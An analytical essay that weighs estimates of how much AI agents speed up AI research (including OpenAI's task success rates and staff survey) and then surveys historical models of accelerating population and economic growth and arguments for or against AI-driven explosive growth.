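The uplift depends little on how well code can replace other work. It is 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 between the two, and 2.9 at an elasticity of 2. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, researchers move their time away from it, so AI must have greatly increased the code they produce per hour (about 23-fold at an elasticity of 0.5) for total output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The larger speed-up in the first case nearly makes up for the poorer substitution.

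The estimate is more sensitive to how much each line of code is worth. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, real output rose only fourfold and the uplift is 2. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. A colleague of Kwa's suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless, which would reduce the uplift to about 1.6. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun rather than because their research needs it. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since commits grew far more than releases. However, Kwa's model could understate the uplift because it leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

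Kwa's estimate is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so both could be right if the uplift roughly quadrupled in about five months. But the poll figures only doubled over a similar period, so it seems more likely that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. An uplift of 2.5 fits the all-developer estimate of 1.4, just as 10 fits a doubling, so the close match between Cotra's figure and the polls isn't strong evidence for either.

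### OpenAI's task records

OpenAI has published less about the overall pace of its progress but more about the work its agents do. In its September report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

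The November update contains a longer series, in which OpenAI estimates that success rates between March and October doubled to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Some rows in this table are broad groups and others are specific tasks. Several figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

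| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at some of the engineering that makes the next model better or cheaper. This is a problem for any forecast that applies one average speed-up to all research, because the slow kinds of work will take up a growing share of the total time, as Amdahl's law describes.

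The rise since March may also reflect changes in what people delegate. The 46% figure understates the gain if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed but can't say by how much.

Use of the agents has grown faster than their success. Agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous work as a working day. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use cost about $2,400 in October, up from $1,500 in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it cost about $23,000 or more.

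A survey of research staff at OpenAI comes closer than spending does to measuring what coding agents are worth. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team with these agents and 60% of its people would be as productive as the full team without them, the agents let the remaining people do the work of a staff about 1.7 times as large. If agents made everyone ten times as fast, people should have been willing to give up far more. Respondents may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues, and results from OpenAI may not apply to Anthropic, but the answers are closer to Kwa's estimate than to 12.

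The same staff credited people rather than AI with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who work on pretraining had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to work on, though one doubted this would last.

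On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so by this comparison progress is only about 17% faster. Heavy use of agents began late in this period, and its effects may show up only in later models. But so far the agents' work has grown elevenfold while the trend has changed only modestly, which makes it harder to believe that a doubling at Anthropic reflects an industry-wide change.

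### Whether real work lags the benchmarks

Naam uses such records to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

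Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed, since an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth as long as they did. If OpenAI's times are for its own experts, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, or about half a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

Only the claim that the gap is widening bears on the pace of progress. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough test. If success falls with task length along the same kind of S-curve that METR uses, the two success rates for each month determine a curve. (The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.)

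| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 80% success, the horizon hardly moved in seven months, which supports Naam. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. Two points are very few for a curve, and 16 minutes is far below the range of the data, so the 80% figures are particularly uncertain. Still, the same records can show stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate chosen.

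The reason is that the curve became flatter. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, and in October they failed for reasons that depended less on length, such as ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such failures, but the adjustment is hard to get right. If one task in five can't be done as stated, no model can reach 80% at any length. Mixing kinds of work has a similar effect, since an agent that usually fails at serving code will fail at many short tasks too.

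How useful an agent is at a given success rate depends on whether a person checks its work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes setting it up and checking the result. At a 23% success rate, the researcher saves about 21 minutes on average. At 46%, the average saving triples to about 63 minutes, even though the agent still fails more than half the time. At that same 46% rate, an agent that had to complete five such tasks in a row without help would succeed only about 2% of the time.

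## The long-run acceleration of population and output

Company records cover only a few years of AI research, but estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years and show that growth has sped up enormously. Some researchers see a single feedback process that has been accelerating since prehistory, while others see long periods of steady growth separated by a few jumps. If the first view is right, it is natural to expect further acceleration, whereas on the second view that would require a new cause on the scale of farming or industry.

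### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes the best-known case for a single process. An idea, unlike a field, can serve any number of people at once, so a larger population gets more inventors without having to share out what they invent. The model starts with output from a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income has fallen back. Income per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore stays constant, which requires

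growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population is. The growth rate of A is then g·p, where g is research productivity per person, and so

growth rate of p = g·p / (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

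Kremer tested this on population estimates that start in one million BC. In these estimates, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line also showed growth close to zero at zero population, as the model predicts.

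He also considered an alternative in which technology grows faster as it advances, regardless of population size. To match the population record, its growth rate would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test compares regions, so it doesn't depend on a long series. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. The table compares density in 1500 with the density his model gives when he chooses g to match the Old World.

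| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If population made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24.

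That is suggestive, but four regions can't separate the effect of population from that of other things that go with land area, such as the number of plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also puts far too few people in the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if research productivity is more than six times as high as the long series implies. Most of that gap disappears if Kremer treats the world as one unit and assumes that 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, so the result depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate of early population.

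### Infinity on Friday the 13th

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a similar curve in 1960 without any economic theory. They extended the trend in world population since the birth of Christ and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their date and Kremer's results fit together well. In his regression that gives long periods more weight, each extra billion people adds 0.504 percentage points of growth. One divided by 0.00504 is 198, so a hyperbola with that coefficient and the 1960 date is

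population in billions = 198 / (2026.87 − year)

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1750 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1900 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.97 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.9 | 7.9 |

The formula matches population up to 1990 partly because it was fitted to Kremer's data, which run to that year. Even so, the 1960 date would still have looked about right if checked against total population in 1990. By 2020 the formula was off by a factor of almost four.

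The slowdown was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. During the 1980s the formula required average growth of 2.4% a year, but actual growth averaged 1.8%. Population had been slightly ahead of the formula in 1970, and slower growth took until about 1990 to erase that lead, so the formula kept fitting total population for about two decades after the process behind it had changed.

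### Why population growth slowed

Kremer's full model predicts such a slowdown. The simple version assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once, but families can only grow so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population falls behind and income rises. People who become richer have more surviving children when incomes are low, but tend to have fewer when incomes are high, because wages and education make raising children more costly. This fall in birth rates is part of the *demographic transition*, and it means that extra output now mostly raises incomes instead of population.

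Technology follows the equation for AI research, with population in place of research labour. If ideas get harder to find, a constant population can't keep technology growing at a constant rate. When population grows at a steady rate n, technology growth settles at r·n, where r is again λ/β. Kremer gives illustrative values of 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for β, so r is 2. These values reproduce both the historical record and modern technology growth of 2% a year with population growth of 1%. Unless something else, such as AI, supplied the extra research, technology growth would eventually fall to 1% if population growth fell to 0.5%, and would fade towards zero if population stopped growing.

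World output shows the break too, though less sharply. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took, starting from the year 1:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but that growth in the last half-century fell far below this trend. Roodman, in an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that countries such as China have kept world output growing by catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once.

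### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He argues that many parts of an economy grow quickly for a while and then slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. Very occasionally, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. This starts a new *growth mode*, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval.

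His preferred model combines three modes with a version of the CES formula, which allows each transition to be sharp or gradual:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The industrial figure looks too short because the economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his model, the shift from farming to industry is very gradual, and growth should keep rising until the economy doubles every 6.3 years.

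Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson adds that human hunters multiplied about 150 times as fast as animal brains grew, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That narrow range depends on how he joins the modes together. When he adds four exponentials instead, the industrial doubling time is 15 years and the next could be anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. Hanson's 1998 email announcing an earlier version, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. The estimate of "weeks" therefore comes from one version of a model based on two transitions in human history and one from biology.

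His model fits the past with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters, so it should fit well. Its forecasts are less accurate. Fitted only to data before 1900, it predicts 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but the actual figure was 37-fold. The simple sum of exponentials predicts 35-fold. The model has also overestimated growth since the paper was published. With the parameters above, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

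### A hyperbola with random shocks

In 2020, Roodman revisited the hyperbolic model and added random shocks, which hit the economy continually and affect its later growth. A smooth curve can't represent events such as the Black Death, which leave a smaller economy that then grows more slowly. He fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019. He estimated b at about 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

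Chance greatly affects when growth explodes in this model. In 20 simulated histories, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others had still not done so by AD 5000. Starting from the actual economy of 2019, however, Roodman estimates the median date for infinite output at 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side. Infinite output is practically certain in the fitted model, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make it merely possible. Using another method, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) had given a similar date of 2052, give or take ten years.

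Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next observation fell among its simulated futures. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four observations since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

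This makes the 2047 date less certain than its narrow range suggests. The range reflects only how precisely past data determine the median within the model. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model has stopped describing the economy, as the population formula stopped describing population.

Roodman doesn't take infinity literally either, because ideas take time to spread and growth may exhaust natural resources. When he adds resources that the economy uses up, explosion turns into collapse. But he does take the instability seriously. Standard growth models avoid it by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. He drops that assumption in an example economy that starts with one unit of technology, one of each other input and one of output. One generation of investment doubles every input, including technology. Doubling the workers and machines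 alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output therefore grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation and 9 in the second.

### How much the early figures can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds very little evidence that growth before the industrial era was hyperbolic. He thinks the record is at least as consistent with a single transition in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

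Most of the early population figures are guesses. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. For earlier dates, Kremer used figures from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) complains that Deevey cited no sources for these figures and that they never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Deevey's estimate for 4000 BC is 86.5 million people, while Kremer's main source gives 7 million.

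Kremer ran his regression on both series and got almost the same coefficient, 0.522 and 0.524. He presents this as a sign that errors in the data don't matter much. But it also shows that the ancient figures contribute little, since a twelvefold disagreement about 4000 BC barely changes the coefficient. The result comes mostly from recent centuries, when everyone agrees that growth sped up.

Economists derive output figures for the early period from the population estimates, assuming that people lived close to subsistence, so the output figures don't provide a separate check on that period. Different population series tend to agree for later dates, but DeLong, who built the output series that Hanson used, warns in a paper on Equitable Growth's website that this agreement doesn't make them correct.

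The two descriptions differ most over the period between farming and industry, where a modest error in the population estimates can reverse the trend. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years before the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, so growth appears to have accelerated. If the population in the year 1 was 50% higher than he assumes, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which would mean growth slowed.

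Kremer points out that random errors in the population estimates would work against his finding that larger populations grew faster. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly. But this argument doesn't address errors that are all in the same direction, or show that growth accelerated in the centuries where the data are weakest.

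Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated archaeological finds from each period as a rough guide to population. Many show a burst of growth in one region, often around the start of intensive farming. He considers them at least weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. In a reply to the post, AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the method works for societies that were changing how they lived and what they made. Garfinkel is also unsure about the method.

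Christiano accepts that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but replies that in the rest of the record, growth is still faster in each long period than in the one before. He also argues that the better data after 1500 show growth rising over several hundred years, which a model of three clean exponentials fits badly. Garfinkel answers that a single transition can also take centuries, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, gave population an unusual boost then.

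The existing data cannot settle whether growth followed a slow transition or a hyperbola. The two look much the same over a few centuries, and only data from earlier periods could distinguish them.

### What counts as a better fit

Roodman's reply to Garfinkel is mainly about method. Any curve fits any data if its errors can take any values. For example, a curve that flattens in 1950 fits world population if every later observation is allowed to lie above it. To compare two descriptions, he argues, researchers have to say in advance how the errors should behave and then check whether they do.

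Kremer tested his model against the data, as Roodman points out, but the results are mixed. One statistic he reports is 2 when successive errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when errors tend to resemble the ones before them. It was 0.84 in his weighted regression on the full data, which suggests that the curve misses something lasting. Roodman's own model fails a similar check, because the observed values are persistently high relative to its predictions in the nineteenth century and low since 1990. Still, both models are specific enough for readers to see where they go wrong. Nobody has yet stated the idea of separate jumps precisely enough to test it in the same way, and Roodman says he knows of no simple theory that would produce such jumps.

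He also objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a b of 1), when any b above zero eventually produces infinity. He is right, and this makes the hyperbola harder to reject, but the early data don't clearly support even the weaker claim that b is above zero. When Garfinkel fitted b to population estimates up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both ordinary exponential growth and a value close to Roodman's 0.55.

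Roodman and Garfinkel disagree less than this suggests. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he grants that the data may be too poor to justify elaborate statistics. Garfinkel considers the two descriptions about equally plausible. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that perfect data would show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

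### Milestones and memory

Other writers measure acceleration by counting important events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), using lists of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall roughly on a straight line, and the gaps shrink towards zero as the milestones approach the present. According to the essay *1960*, he took the infinity at the end of such trends very seriously.

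But this line could appear even if important inventions had always come at a steady rate, as long as whoever drew up the list remembered recent ones better. Such a list might have one event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on. In chronological order, the last three waits between events are 40, 20 and 10 years. Each wait is half as long as the one before, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A scholar in ancient Rome with the same kind of memory would have drawn the same line, ending in his own time.

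How events are counted adds to the problem. A modern list may include the telephone, the computer and the internet as separate events, while "agriculture" is a single entry covering thousands of years of work on dozens of crops. Using lists by several authors doesn't help much if they all count this way.

Population and output are better measures in this respect, because a person in the year 1000 counts the same as a person today. But plotting them can bring back part of the problem. *1960* charts the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020, again on logarithmic axes, and shows a nearly straight line that breaks around 1960. A commenter on a copy of the essay, *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, redrew the chart with 2050 or 2100 as the reference date. The recent points moved closer together, and a straight line passed through nearly all of them.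 The chart alone therefore can't show when the trend broke, or whether it did. The list of doubling times is better evidence of a slowdown because it needs no reference date.

Performance figures for a single kind of technology don't depend on which events people remember and list. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that, over a long enough span, every relevant measure of computing hardware improved faster than exponentially. This is real evidence that computing accelerated, but it doesn't show that technology as a whole did, since people study computers partly because they have improved so quickly.

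## What earlier transitions can say about the next one

Whether growth sped up along one curve or in a few jumps, it is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago. Many people who write about AI treat that record as a reason to expect, or at least allow for, another speed-up. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economic growth has risen sharply at least twice, with farming and with industry.
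2. The waits between such rises have become shorter.
3. AI could cause another one.
4. Therefore nobody should dismiss the possibility of a rapid transition soon.

The safest premise is that growth has sped up before. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses Roodman's output series, in which yearly growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The ancient figure is close to a guess, but hardly anyone disputes the later rise. Davidson asks whether growth could pass 30% a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. Some people's objection that 30% is too far outside past experience would once have ruled out 0.3%, and later 3%.

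### What two or three cases say about dates

Two transitions have only one interval between them, so premise 2 needs a third event, such as the start of Hanson's hunting mode about two million years ago. Even then, the predicted date of the next transition depends almost entirely on how one counts.

| Assumption | Dates used | Next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal waits in years | 10,000 BC, 1700 | about AD 13,400 |
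| Each wait shorter by the same factor | 2 million BC, 10,000 BC, 1700 | about 1770 |
| The same, with the dates when each of Hanson's modes became the largest | 2 million BC, 4900 BC, 2020 | about 2044 |
| The same, for each tenfold rise in growth | 5000 BC, 1400, 1900 | about 1940 |
| Equal numbers of doublings | 7 or 8 doublings from early farming to 1750, and 7 since | about now |

Two of these dates have already passed without a transition, and another is more than eleven thousand years away. The rows that give a date in this century have no better basis than the others. Davidson also doubts that anyone could find a pattern in so few cases.

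Fitting a curve to the whole record doesn't solve the problem. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But models of this kind typically imply that the economy should already be growing by about 7% a year. Davidson kept the accelerating mechanism but started from the actual rate of about 3.5%, which delayed the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years.

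The economist Matt Clancy raises a different weakness of premise 3 in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. If every major technology counts as a trial, most did not accelerate growth. Anyone who expects AI to do so needs a reason to compare it with farming rather than with electricity.

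Davidson tries to do without such a reason by arguing from ignorance. If nobody really understands why growth rose so much, or why it then held steady for over a century, nobody can be confident that it won't rise again. People in 1600 may have been unable to imagine industrial production, but they would have been wrong to conclude from this that growth couldn't increase.

This is enough to support the modest conclusion in step 4, but not to give a probability. The same ignorance means we can't rule out stagnation, which Davidson considers highly plausible because population growth is slowing. In a survey of economists that he cites, the average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was about 2.1% a year, and nobody gave even a 10% chance to an average above 6%. He notes that the survey included only twentieth-century growth data and did not mention advanced AI.

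### Labour that investment can multiply

In the stronger version of the argument, the cause is feedback from output to inputs. Davidson calls an input *accumulable* if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because companies can invest part of what they earn in more machines. People were accumulable too until the demographic transition ended this feedback from output to population. Davidson dates that change to about 1880 in richer countries.

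| Period | What extra output produces | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Rising |
| Since 1880 | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly constant |
| If AI can replace workers | More AI workers, who have more ideas | Rising again |

This explains why electricity and computers didn't speed up growth. They made workers more productive, but companies still couldn't manufacture workers. It also makes the argument depend less on poor data from ancient times, because standard models of modern growth predict the same thing when machines can replace labour.

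Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a simple condition. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs except technology rise by 1%, and let r be the returns to research effort, here for the whole economy. Growth accelerates if

d + r > 1

Doubling the inputs multiplies output directly by 2^d. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. If the two exponents add up to more than 1, output more than doubles, which allows an even larger increase in the next round.

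Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 for r from a study of American productivity, so d must be above 0.68 for the two to sum to more than 1. In today's economy, investment adds machines but not workers. If d is about 0.4, capital's share of income, the sum is only 0.72. If AI can do all the work, doubling the machines and the AI workers should roughly double output, so d is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. The condition can therefore hold even if new ideas become much harder to find. It fails if something investment can't supply, such as land, keeps d too low.

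### Three routes to explosive growth

Increasing returns of this kind are the first of three drivers that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The second needs no new technology after the AI itself, only AI workers cheap enough for companies to add quickly. In their model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. The savings rate then has to be about 20%, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain needs ten times as many operations, the required savings rate is 100%, which is impossible. Computing costs were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold disadvantage would disappear in roughly eight years. The estimate leaves out the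 cost of robots, though, and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

The third driver is a one-time gain from automating most of the economy, which could raise output enough within a decade or two to make growth explosive, even if growth later returns to normal. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument the least, because it assumes unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

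They also judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all of the work people do:

| Objection | Main reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains make restrictions hard to maintain | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about 100-fold first | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
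| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Partial automation is still worth a lot | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Adding AI workers may be enough | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | Too few tasks depend on this | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | They didn't make labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
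| Physics limits growth | The limits are far away | Very unlikely |

Nine weak objections can still add up to a strong one. If "unlikely" means 15%, "very unlikely" means 5%, and the objections are independent, the chance that all nine fail is only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because AI good enough to get round one bottleneck would probably get round others, which raises the chance that all nine objections fail. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

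Davidson is more cautious. In the main part of his report, he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance above 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance above one-third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he puts the overall probability at about 30%.

### Transitions that took generations

The mechanism shows that growth could accelerate, but not how quickly companies would adopt AI. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford starts with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. Someone who saw it pumping water out of a mine might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

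Early steam engines moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills. They used so much fuel that they paid only where coal was cheap, and they were too heavy for a vehicle. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, so tractors became practical only with the petrol engine. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because horses still had to carry goods from the station to farms and houses.

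Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines by the flow of work instead of along a central shaft.

Crawford accepts that transitions have become faster. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that AI will take decades. He also thinks sustained growth above 10% a year is possible afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take a similar view in "AI as Normal Technology". According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, though they don't deny that it will matter greatly. The essay adds that most people would have considered that fast before ChatGPT.

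Crawford's examples combine the time it takes to make a technology good enough with the time it takes to reorganise work around it. AI may shorten the first delay much more than the second. In October 2024, he listed little memory and little ability to plan among AI's weaknesses. Less than two years later, models were completing software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, whereas steam engines needed generations for comparable improvements. But better models don't remove the need for retraining, new premises or new laws.

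Erdil and Besiroglu use the same period to argue that governments can't hold back such a valuable technology. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but both were smuggled out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This supports their point about bans, but it also fits Crawford's, because industry still took generations to spread.

Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the length of the delay. If automation eventually multiplies output by 10,000, spreading that gain evenly over 80 years gives growth of 12% a year, while spreading it over 35 years gives 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They add that most of the gains would come near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that hold back the rest.

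### Weak links across the economy

A model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explains how a century of automation could leave growth unchanged. In Clancy's version, inventing something requires many tasks, all of them necessary. Every year the tasks become 1% harder and machines take over 1% of them. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which then have 1% more workers. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

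In this model, AI can make growth explosive by automating tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or by automating all of them, so that no human task holds back the rest. If AI automates tasks slowly and incompletely, the pattern of the twentieth century would continue.

Jones and Tonetti estimate what this implies for the coming decades, using American data since 1950. They find that automation was essential to past growth. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity would have disappeared. (Productivity here means output relative to the labour and capital used.)

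They then simulate the future with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually do every task, incomes become infinite around 2060. That fast scenario describes a different economy from the outset, because its growth starts at 4.2% a year, about double the rate in the other one.

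Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary, and the results depend on shaky measurements. They asked ChatGPT's research tool how quickly machines had taken over tasks, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their smaller estimates of AI's effect also depend on what displaced workers do next. They calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI did half of all paid work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If the displaced workers moved to the jobs that people still do, doubling the workforce there, the same formula would give 48%.

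The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. In the next table, the elasticity is still 0.3 and AI labour for the automated tasks is unlimited. The last two columns spread the larger gain evenly over 10 or 30 years.

| Tasks AI can't do | Gain if nothing moves | Gain if all labour and capital move to those tasks | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 times | 7 times | 22% a year | 7% a year |
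| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 39% a year | 12% a year |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 53% a year | 15% a year |

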